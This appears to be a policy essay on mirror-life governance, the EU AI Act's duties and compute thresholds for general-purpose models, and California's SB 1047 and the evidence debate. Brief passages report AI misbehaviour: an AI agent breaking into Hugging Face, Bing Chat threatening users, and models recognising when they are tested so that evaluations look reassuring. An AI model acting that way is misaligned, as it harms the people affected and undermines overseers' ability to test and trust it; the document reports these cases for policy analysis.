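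Synthetic biology has meanwhile advanced. *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, an October 2026 Straits Times article by academics in Singapore, describes SpudCell, which researchers at the University of Minnesota assembled from non-living chemicals. It has ordinary handedness and can copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. The article also cites Dario Amodei's argument that a sufficiently powerful AI model could considerably shorten the time to a mirror bacterium. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that current models predict mirror components poorly because they have little training data, but that AI may still speed up progress.

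The chemist Ting Zhu, of Westlake University in Hangzhou, makes mirror molecules and thinks a mirror organism is much further off than the public debate implies. Zhu (2025) writes in *Nature* that Zhu's group took nearly four years to make the longest mirror protein chain reported by then. A living cell needs hundreds or thousands of components, and the structures of many are still unknown.

### Whether it would thrive or infect

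Some sceptics consider only whether mirror life can be made. One expert quoted in Cara (2026), *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, dismissed the threat because "no one's ever come close to making mirror life". This is a reason to doubt that anyone will make mirror bacteria soon, but it has no bearing on what the bacteria would do if somebody made them.

Other objections concern the biology. Zhu notes that a mirror bacterium would contain complex sugars, whose handedness is less uniform in nature, so it might provoke a stronger immune response than mirror proteins do alone. Imperiale and Casadevall (2026), in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, add that some ordinary bacteria have right-handed amino acids in their outer coats, and that the immune system can make antibodies against them, as it did in response to a vaccine based on the coat of the anthrax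 bacterium. The immune system would therefore have some defence against mirror bacteria, though Imperiale and Casadevall would not want to depend on it.

They also suggest that mirror microbes may already exist undetected, since biologists cannot grow most microbes in a laboratory. If so, other life may be able to cope with them. There is no evidence for this yet, but a search would be worthwhile.

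The US National Academies held a workshop on the subject in September 2025. Their *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) reports that participants disagreed about whether mirror organisms could survive in the wild, and that one concluded that significant evidence for judging the threat was lacking. The most direct way to get that evidence would be to make a mirror organism, but doing so would create the danger being studied.

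Researchers can study mirror bacteria indirectly. *Microbial Primer* points out that the mismatch in handedness works in both directions, so researchers can expose ordinary bacteria to mirror nutrients to estimate how mirror bacteria would fare among ordinary ones. They can also test how far predators and immune responses depend on handedness. *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets* used computer simulations to examine how well antibiotics bind to mirror versions of their targets.

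The sceptics have good reasons to think the worst outcome is less likely than the warning suggests, but they have not shown that it is implausible. The organism also seems to offer little, since its main proposed use is to make mirror molecules, which chemists can make in other ways. In the earlier numerical example, acting now was better when the measures gave up little and late measures worked badly, and both conditions hold here. A ban is also easier to reverse than a release, because governments can lift it if experiments are reassuring.

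### Where the line should go

Nearly everyone in the debate distinguishes mirror molecules from mirror organisms. Mirror molecules cannot reproduce, and some make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. Etelcalcetide, a drug for dialysis patients with overactive parathyroid glands, is made almost entirely of right-handed amino acids. The UK government's expert advice note *Mirror life* (2025) warns that a ban on everything called "mirror life" could stop work on useful treatments and materials.

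Imperiale and Casadevall reach a similar conclusion with a test they designed for experiments on dangerous germs. Under the test, the research should address a serious threat to humanity, suitable experts should have weighed the benefits and risks, and researchers should be able to minimise the danger. Mirror molecules largely pass, although nobody knows what very stable ones might do in the environment over many years. Mirror organisms fail because there are safer ways to make the molecules, and a factory producing them in bulk could hardly operate inside a maximum-security laboratory.

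The dispute is over the intermediate steps. Adamala and colleagues would prevent anyone from making a complete set of mirror genes, or a set of mirror proteins sufficient for a cell. They would also consider monitoring purchases of the building blocks of mirror DNA and RNA. They would not restrict other work on mirror molecules or most research on synthetic cells.

Some scientists would draw the line earlier, at a mirror ribosome. Ribosomes make proteins in cells, and a mirror version would make mirror proteins. At the National Academies workshop, one participant thought it might be a red line, while another said that major technical hurdles might still remain between it and a living organism. Zhu argues that a mirror ribosome would probably drastically speed up drug discovery. Zhu's group has been trying to build a simplified one since 2016, so Zhu would lose more than most from a ban but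 also knows the difficulties unusually well. A ban at this step would have a real medical downside, unlike a ban on the organism, which would have almost none.

Zhu considers restrictions on basic research premature and compares them to banning alternating current long before cities had electricity. Zhu would instead make the first self-replicating cell of ordinary handedness a checkpoint. A mirror cell would be much harder to build, so governments would still have time to write rules after the checkpoint was reached. The proposal is close to a conditional commitment, and it would avoid restricting useful work for decades if a mirror cell proved impossible.

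SpudCell shows how hard such a checkpoint is to apply. Less than a year after Zhu's article, researchers had this synthetic cell dividing, though only for a few generations. It probably falls short of what Zhu meant, but a government using this checkpoint would have to decide beforehand how many generations count. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that adaptive governance gives little protection because there are few reliable warning signs. The Singapore academics suggest increasing scrutiny gradually as research gets closer to a self-replicating mirror organism. That seems better than a single checkpoint, provided someone is responsible for monitoring the research. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* notes that there is no established mechanism for deciding which research to restrict and which to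 monitor.

### Recommendations and one funding rule

After a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed it would not pose severe risks. Scientists met again in Paris in June and in Manchester in September. Two members of the original group wrote in Think Global Health that, to the best of their knowledge, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped, but they warned that self-restraint was not enough.

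Two international bodies responded with advice, but neither can compel laboratories to follow it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life*, a brief for the secretary-general published on March 9, 2026, calls the risks of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high" and those of mirror molecules low. It recommends a global forum to define red lines. UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and called for a precautionary worldwide moratorium.

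A new United States policy on dangerous gain-of-function research prohibits federal funding for creating mirror organisms. The administration released the policy on July 28, 2026, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Three days later, Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) still wrote in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* that governments had not articulated policy responses. The American rule is easy to miss because it consists of one short sentence in two footnotes.

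The prohibition is also narrow. The footnotes mention organisms but not their components, so a mirror ribosome would probably remain eligible for a grant unless officials saw a substantial risk that the project would produce an organism. The U.S. Government policy does not generally prohibit purely computational work. Institutions that receive federal research money must report each year any privately funded work of the prohibited kind, but the policy only encourages them to stop it.

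RAND published its strategy in the same week. Kalra and colleagues want the United States to work with China and other scientific powers on shared risk assessments, and to start early on treaties and legislation because these take years. They consider secrecy unworkable and destabilising. They also say the United States should commit to never developing mirror life, even if it suspects another country of doing so. Few governments would have accepted such advice about the atomic bomb, but it makes more sense for mirror life because a mirror bacterium would endanger the country that made it and give no protection against anyone else's.

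The most recent large meeting took place in Singapore on September 28 and 29. Its academic hosts proposed that Singapore's research funders refuse to support the creation of mirror life. They acknowledged that no binding global prohibition exists and that many existing restrictions do not apply to private funding.

### Why early agreement was easier

Very few people stood to lose from restrictions on mirror bacteria. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons, which already existed when experts were raising the alarm and which gave their owners a strategic advantage. Mirror bacteria offered no such advantage, and no company sold them. Dozens of groups studied mirror molecules, but only a few scientists hoped to eventually make a mirror organism, and several of them helped write the warning. The bird flu researchers of 2011, by contrast, had finished their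 experiments before the public argument began.

According to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), an account of a meeting in Geneva, public agencies in the United States, China and Europe paid for the early science of mirror life, while much of the recent campaigning about it has had links to philanthropies concerned with existential risk. Outside money can shape which dangers get attention, and here it helped organise a field before any industry had formed. Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* asks whether the stakes in AI are too high for its developers to show similar restraint. AI companies have far more to give up, including customers and revenue.

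The agreement is weakest where people have something to lose, as in the argument over the ribosome. The UN board also expects continued progress to make mirror life cheaper and simpler to create, so more people may become able to attempt it. Kalra and colleagues think some scientists may still try because those scientists reject the warnings, believe they can control the risks or want a weapon.

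## The EU AI Act: a law about uses meets general-purpose models

The European Union designed its AI law around uses. It later added rules for models based on what the models can do, and by December 2026 those rules were further along than much of the original law.

### Sorting systems by purpose

In April 2021 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, published its *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The proposal sorted AI systems by what people use them for. It would ban a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities and, with some exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places.

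The next tier down was high-risk systems, which companies could sell if they met requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security. Some were safety components of products that already needed outside approval, such as machinery. The rest were listed in Annex III, which included software for selecting job applicants and judging who should get a loan. Makers of chatbots and deepfakes mostly had to tell people they were dealing with AI, and nearly everything else was left to voluntary codes.

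A system's tier depended on its "intended purpose", an idea from product safety law. The Commission limited Annex III to systems whose risks had already materialised or were likely to soon, and it could later add uses within areas fixed by the law. People who want to govern present uses recommend something close to this.

The design fit poorly with models that have no fixed purpose. Suppose a company trains a language model on much of the web and rents it to anyone who will pay. One customer uses it to write birthday verses, and another builds a tool that ranks job applicants. Because the company never intended its model for hiring, all the high-risk duties fall on the firm selling the hiring tool. That firm must ensure that the training data is suitable, although it has never seen the data. If the model is biased against older applicants, the company that trained it is the only one able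 to correct the bias at the source, but it has no obligation to do so. By 2021, OpenAI was already renting out its GPT-3 model in much this way, having started the previous year.

### Before and after ChatGPT

National governments, which negotiate EU laws through the Council, noticed the gap early. In November 2021 Slovenia, then chairing the Council, proposed leaving general-purpose systems out of the law unless somebody gave one a purpose that the law covered. France, the next chair, instead proposed in May 2022 that developers meet some of the high-risk requirements if their systems might be put to high-risk uses. The Council adopted a version of the French proposal on December 6, 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Under this version, a developer's duties still depended on what customers might do with the system.

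The European Parliament, which must also approve EU laws, dropped that link. In June 2023 it voted for separate duties on foundation models that applied however customers used them, including identifying and reducing foreseeable risks. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, attributes the separate regime for models to the arrival of systems such as ChatGPT. That seems right, but governments had already spent a year trying to fit general-purpose systems into the law.

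In the autumn of 2023 Spain, chairing the Council, proposed stricter rules for more powerful models. Germany, France and Italy objected, under pressure from their own AI companies, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha were building foundation models. Parliament officials walked out over the change of course, Brussels Signal (2023) reported.

On November 18 Italy, France and Germany circulated a short paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI systems "rather than in the technology itself". They opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and any extra tier of rules for the most powerful ones. Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, quoted by The Decoder, added that Europe had to regulate applications if it wanted to compete at the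 top level. CCIA Europe and other industry associations also wanted rules only for high-risk applications.

Under the governments' proposal, each developer would still have to publish a "model card" describing its model's capabilities, limits and safety tests. There would be no penalties at first, but governments could introduce them if companies repeatedly broke the code of conduct during an observation period. This resembles a conditional commitment, but the trigger is weak because it depends on failures of transparency. A developer that honestly described a model capable of helping someone make a nerve agent would have met its obligations. The hiring example also counts against the claim that risk lies in the application, because the flaw in that example is in the model and every application inherits it.

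Parliament insisted on putting rules for foundation models in the law itself, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. The Commission offered a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the duties, and negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. The AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024. The three governments failed to prevent a special tier for powerful models, but developers got a year without fines and a voluntary code as the main way to comply.

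### Two sets of duties

The final Act has separate duties for AI systems and general-purpose models. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* explains that the duties for systems depend on the context in which people use them, while those for models apply whatever the model's ultimate use.

Anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Under European Commission guidelines, a model generally counts as general-purpose if training it took more than 10^23 computing operations and it can generate language, images or video.

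The Act places stricter duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models or others with an equivalent impact. The Commission's examples include making chemical or biological weapons easier to develop, and losing control of a model that acts autonomously. These developers must notify the Commission, test their models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Developers who publish their models' weights are exempt from some of the ordinary paperwork but none of these stricter duties, because safeguards are harder to apply once anyone can download a model.

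This rule judges a model's capabilities relative to other models. A model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so legislators did not have to predict which ability would prove dangerous. The drawback is that a model can fall behind the leaders and still be just as useful to a terrorist.

### Estimating capability from compute

Legislators also needed a sign of capability that officials could use before a model's release, and they chose training compute. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations.

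Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research service, explain how to estimate the total. A language model reads its training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To make a prediction from each token, the computer performs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for every parameter, one of the adjustable numbers that make up the model. Working out how to improve those numbers takes about four more. For N parameters and D tokens, the total is therefore roughly

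C = (2 + 4) × N × D = 6ND.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25, nearly four times the threshold. A more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, so the formula's estimate is about 6% too low.

Officials can also estimate training compute from the number of chips and how long they run. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, an earlier paper with the same main title, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that speed, about 53,000 chips would reach 10^25 operations in a week, and 5,300 would reach it in ten weeks. In practice it would take longer, because chips seldom run at full speed.

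According to the Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, developers allocate computing power in advance, so they know early whether a model will cross the threshold. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing. Erben and colleagues think that developers usually know at least a week before the main training run begins. By contrast, officials can test a model's abilities only after training and count its users only after release.

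Compute has other advantages. Models trained with more of it have generally been more capable, so a company that cuts compute to avoid the rule will usually end up with a weaker model. Training cost also rises with compute. The Commission estimated that training a model at the threshold costs tens of millions of euros, so most small firms fall below it.

The threshold thus lets a regulator respond to a capability that is still only predicted, although the prediction is vague. Erben and colleagues concede that an early notice may be of little use for assessing risk, because the model does not exist yet. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend using compute only as a first filter to select models for officials to examine, and then testing the finished model to determine what safeguards it needs. The Act largely follows this approach. Its preamble, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, describes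 compute as "one of the relevant approximations" for capability. A developer can also try to persuade the Commission that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk.

### How the threshold goes wrong

As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold catches more models every year, including some that are no longer especially advanced. Erben and colleagues projected that anywhere from 25 to 2,007 models would have passed 10^25 operations by various dates between August 2025 and August 2026. They recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 so that officials could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

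The threshold can also miss capable models. Better methods get more ability from the same amount of training, and Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can help a model as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute. A developer can also build on an existing model, or give a finished one more computing time for each answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that the EU threshold does not count the computing used to produce answers.

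These errors need opposite corrections. More efficient training is a reason to lower the threshold, while cheaper chips and a shortage of officials are reasons to raise it. The Commission can change the number, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the Act has no automatic formula for this. Raising it to 10^26 would free officials from overseeing many older models, but the presumption would then miss more of the models whose ability comes from efficient training.

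Which computation to count is also disputed. In 2024 Heim and Koessler wanted to count only the main training run, because later fine-tuning usually added about 1%. The Act's preamble counts the computation used for everything a developer does to improve a model before release, including generating artificial training data. In 2025 Erben and colleagues, including Heim, recommended counting all computation that directly contributes to changing a released model's parameters, with specific exceptions. They acknowledged that their advice would probably have been different a year earlier.

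Wrongly including a harmless model is easier to correct than missing a dangerous one. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer has a strong incentive to tell the Commission. If a dangerous model stays below it, the Commission can designate the model as a systemic risk, but only after somebody notices the danger, and the developer gains nothing by pointing it out. A threshold that is somewhat too low is therefore the safer mistake, as long as the Commission has enough staff to deal with the notices. It may not have enough. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff.

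The thresholds depart from the technology-neutral approach of the original law, as CERRE objects, but that approach had already failed to fit these models.

### The position in December 2026

The two halves of the Act have moved at different speeds.

| Part of the Act | What triggers the duty | Original start | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Use | February 2025 | In force, with new bans from December 2, 2026 |
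| Labels for chatbots and deepfakes | Use | August 2026 | In force |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | Use | August 2026 | Postponed to December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Use | August 2027 | Postponed to August 2, 2028 |
| General-purpose models | Type of model | August 2025 | In force, with fines possible since August 2, 2026 |
| Models with systemic risk | Capability, presumed from compute | August 2025 | In force, with fines possible since August 2, 2026 |

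Developers of general-purpose models can show that they comply with the Act by following a code of practice, which independent experts finished in July 2025. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Signing is voluntary, but Meta must still comply with the Act and show that it does in some other way. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

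Since August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set about safety, security and outside evaluations, and another sent to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

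In July, days before these powers took effect, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many such incidents they had experienced and what they had changed as a result. It also describes an open letter in which researchers, campaigners and two members of the European Parliament warned that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and called for the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results.

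Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said of the risks from the most advanced models that "Europe anticipated this development", according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. This is only partly true. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for such models, and legislators added them because ChatGPT had made the capabilities of general-purpose AI visible. But legislators agreed on duties concerning cyberattacks and loss of control before the more dangerous capabilities appeared, and more than two years before the Hugging Face break-in.

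The Act may still address some dangers late because it generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission interprets the duties to notify it and assess risks as covering the development of models intended for sale, but a company could keep a powerful model for its own research.

### Why rules for present uses were postponed

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the high-risk duties for hiring, lending and other listed uses. It took effect on July 27, six days before those duties would have begun. It gives administrative reasons for the delay. The technical standards for compliance were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise companies. Starting on time would therefore have cost companies much more than legislators had expected.

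The result is nearly the opposite of what France, Germany and Italy wanted in 2023. The Commission can fine the developer of a foundation model, while a company selling software that ranks job applicants has another year before the Act's main duties apply to it.

The delay came from the difficulty of turning familiar concerns into workable rules, not from doubt about the harm. The Commission had listed these uses because their risks were already apparent or close. But somebody had to decide what "accuracy" requires of a credit score and of a machine's safety system, and 27 governments had to appoint supervisors. By contrast, the model duties apply to far fewer companies, and one office in Brussels enforces them. This is more the pacing problem than Collingridge's dilemma, because the harms were known but the rules against them still took time to write and money to follow.

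The postponement is only weak evidence that future risks distract from present ones, though critics who hold that view might see it as proof. The delays occurred mainly in standards bodies and national administrations, which do not enforce the model duties. Companies' complaints about the burden are more likely to have influenced the postponement, since the high-risk duties affect many more companies than the model duties do.

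The postponement will also have effects after 2027, because a company that puts a high-risk system on the market before the new date can generally keep selling it without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A hiring tool launched in the autumn of 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years, and the applicants it wrongly rejects would lack protections that were originally due to apply from August 2026.

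Yet the EU has also used the same regulation to act quickly on a present use. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation under another law into the social network X, after its Grok chatbot produced sexualised images of people without their consent. By July legislators had agreed to ban AI systems that make such images, and the ban took effect on December 2. It covers systems intended to make these images, as well as systems built for other purposes that foreseeably and repeatably produce them without adequate safeguards.

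## California's frontier AI bills and the demand for evidence

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to prevent catastrophes that no AI model was yet known to be able to cause. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked for rules based more firmly on evidence. A year later he signed a narrower bill, SB 53. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills to address the same kinds of disaster, so the debate over them was largely about how much evidence a government needs before it acts.

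### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered a model if training it took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. From 2027, a state agency would have revised the compute threshold every year. The cost threshold would have changed only with inflation, so small companies would not have come under the bill just because computing became cheaper.

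The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The term also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model that did something criminal with little human supervision. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

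The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (full text in AGORA, 2024) would have required developers, before training a model, to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and write and publish a safety protocol. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, they would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The bill would have barred them from releasing the model if an "unreasonable risk" remained.

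An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year, and the developer would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30% for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, the maximum would have been $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a repeat.

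Eight members of Congress from California opposed the bill, writing to Newsom that its concerns were "hypothetical", and some technology executives called them science fiction, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. OpenAI opposed the bill too. Developers who publish their models' weights feared being held responsible for what strangers did with modified copies. The shutdown duty applied only to copies under the developer's control, but the duty to take reasonable care extended to many modified copies. "Reasonable" was also a vague standard for a new industry, and developers might not have learned what it meant until they were in court.

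### The veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill selected models by size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous, so a law about large ones could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether the system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

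These two objections lead to different laws. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, a capability-based rule should cover more models and select them by a better measure than compute. If the danger depends on the setting, the state should write use-based rules for settings such as hospitals and banks. Those rules would miss the small, specialised models that worried Newsom. A small model that could help someone design a virus, for example, might never be used in a hospital or bank.

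The complaint about basic functions also does not address the reason for a capability-based rule. A model that writes birthday verses for one customer may be able to help another attack a power grid, and the developer has to secure the model before knowing who its customers will be. Mowshowitz, in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, argues that the alternative is to let companies develop models unsafely and then restrict how people use them, with no way to enforce the restrictions. This claim is too strong, because courts punish people who commit fraud with a computer. It is more convincing for a model that acts without instructions, since there may be no user to punish.

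Newsom demanded less evidence in his veto message than many people who quote it suggest. He wanted a solution informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI capabilities, which is a forecast based on data. He wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe, and he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. Yet he also praised federal work on "demonstrable risks" and state bills on "specific, known risks", descriptions that a capability nobody has demonstrated cannot meet. He did not specify how much evidence would have been enough, and he asked a group of experts to help work that out.

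### The case for a high standard

Rishi Bommasani, an AI researcher at Stanford, and 16 co-authors made a more careful case for evidence in a 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They argued that if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy, the risks it addresses should meet a high evidentiary standard. Limiting this standard to highly committal policy matters because a ban or a licensing system creates officials, costs and habits that are hard to undo. A mistake may therefore last for decades, while a mistaken reporting rule mostly creates unnecessary paperwork.

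They also called for research on marginal risk, the risk a new technology adds to existing dangers. If 4 in 100 beginners could complete a dangerous laboratory procedure with textbooks and a search engine, and 5 in 100 could do it with a chatbot as well, the chatbot's marginal risk is one percentage point. Rules about chatbots would not stop the four who could succeed without one. SB 1047 used the same idea when it excluded harm from information people could get elsewhere. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, goes further and would not depart from existing regulation until people understand the marginal risks.

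Marginal risk is worth measuring, but the result depends on the baseline. If testers compare each new model with the one before it, ten successive models could each add only one percentage point, yet together raise beginners' success rate from 4% to 14%. The baseline therefore has to stay fixed at what people could do before any of these models existed. Before a model's release, only its developer, or someone the developer gives access to, can run the trial.

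### The reply: the evidence is biased

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) makes this dependence on developers part of its argument. The paper objects to treating the available evidence as a fair sample of the risks, not to using evidence, because companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a search assistant that sometimes became hostile and threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause, so other developers could not learn from it.

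Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. A tester can easily catch a model insulting an ethnic group, but subtler associations that persist after the developer has trained the insults away are harder to detect. Harms without precedent leave no evidence until they happen. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew successfully nine times before it was destroyed on its tenth launch in 1986. The example supports a slightly different point, because evidence of the danger existed and the record of success made it easier to discount. Engineers had seen damaged seals on earlier shuttle flights, and some had warned against the launch.

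Money may bias the evidence further. Technology companies employ many AI researchers and fund many others. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors, including a vice president at Meta and several company founders, had company affiliations that it did not list. A note was later added to the article disclosing that some authors had unlisted affiliations, but not what those affiliations were. The omission was a fault, but it does not show that the argument for a high standard is wrong.

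The paper compares the demand for more evidence on AI with earlier demands about tobacco and fossil fuels. It prints three statements calling for more evidence before action and invites readers to guess the subject of each. The statements come from a doctor who testified to Congress about smoking in 1965, a scientist who opposed action on climate change in 1990, and the 2024 letter to Newsom about SB 1047.

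*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) describes this history in more detail. Studies in the 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer, and one from 1954 found that smokers had a 52% higher death rate than nonsmokers. The tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm, but they told the public that the science was uncertain. The first federal rule, in 1966, required a one-line warning on each packet. The oil industry had a similar record. In 1968, a report for its trade association, the American Petroleum Institute, connected rising carbon dioxide with melting ice caps and rising seas. Exxon's researchers later predicted global warming quite accurately, while the company publicly stressed the doubts.

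The comparison with AI is only partly fair. Tobacco companies concealed strong evidence that their products were already killing people. In 2024 nobody had strong evidence that AI would cause mass casualties, and several AI companies were publishing warnings about their own products. Bommasani and colleagues say they do not attribute the tobacco companies' motives to AI developers. People who ask for evidence are sometimes right, as were the biologists who saw no great danger in gene splicing. But in AI, as in tobacco, the companies with the most to lose from regulation also hold the best information about the risk.

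### Whether the reply supports costly rules

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. Banning a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing evidence. Their list of 15 goals includes registering powerful models, reporting incidents, protecting employees who raise concerns and having outsiders assess risks.

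One of their best arguments is that requiring every developer to document risks removes the advantage of not looking for them. Lawyers often advise engineers not to describe a product's dangers in an email, because a plaintiff may later use it in court. Without a legal duty to keep records, a company that investigates its own risks can therefore end up worse off than one that does not.

This argument does not justify expensive restrictions. The possibility that biased evidence hides a danger is a reason to look for the danger, but it is not evidence of how large the danger is or whether a ban would help. Justifying a ban on a model's release requires a further argument, for instance that the harm would be irreversible. Even the process rules need some limit on cost, just as monitoring in the earlier numerical example was worth buying only up to a certain price. Casper and colleagues answer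 that the largest developers have already promised to do the most burdensome things on their list, but promising to do something does not reduce its cost, and companies that agreed to admit outside evaluators have found it expensive.

By this test, SB 1047's requirements for safety protocols, test records, audits and incident reports were mainly process rules, and the limited evidence was a reason to adopt them. The bill also banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. This ban was a substantive rule, so it was fair to hesitate over it while evidence was limited. Newsom's request for better evidence was therefore a stronger reason to remove the ban than to reject the whole bill.

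### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report began as a project of the governments at a 2023 summit in Britain. Its first full edition, published in January 2025 and quoted by Bommasani and colleagues, calls this problem an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act on limited evidence may adopt measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared and may even make it impossible to reduce the harm, for instance if capabilities improve suddenly.

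Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that acting too early can entrench ineffective measures. This applies Collingridge's power problem to regulation, since a bad rule can be as hard to remove as a bad technology. They also say that evidence on AI's risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess, and they find that models have become better at recognising when someone is testing them. This worsens the dilemma, because a reassuring test result is weaker evidence than it was two years earlier and a dangerous ability may not show up before release.

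In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help beginners make biological weapons. The companies acted on a much lower standard of evidence than proof that the danger existed.

### The experts' report of June 2025

The experts Newsom had asked for advice published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on June 17, 2025. Its three leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had also signed the 2024 article, and Bommasani was one of its two lead writers. The report counts comparisons with past cases, modelling, simulations and adversarial testing as evidence, alongside harms already observed, so it does not require proof of harm before any regulation.

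Its example is a nuclear weapon, which people can reliably predict would do extensive harm without watching one explode. This is a good answer to anyone who accepts only observed harm as evidence, but it makes predicting AI's harms look easier than it is. Frisch and Peierls could work from physics and still got the critical mass badly wrong, and AI forecasters have no comparable theory.

A second case is the internet. Its designers built its early security for a small community of people who trusted one another. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that was supposed to count the machines on the network. It copied itself out of control and affected 5% to 10% of those machines within a day. Morris was convicted, but the weaknesses remained and became harder to fix as businesses moved onto the network. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the opportunity to make good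 early choices about AI may not last.

The report also records how much had changed since the veto less than nine months earlier.

- In February 2025 Anthropic wrote that its next model had a substantial probability of needing stronger safeguards. In May it added them to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.
- In April OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping beginners create known biological threats. Its o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test.
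- Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for helping with serious cyberattacks.

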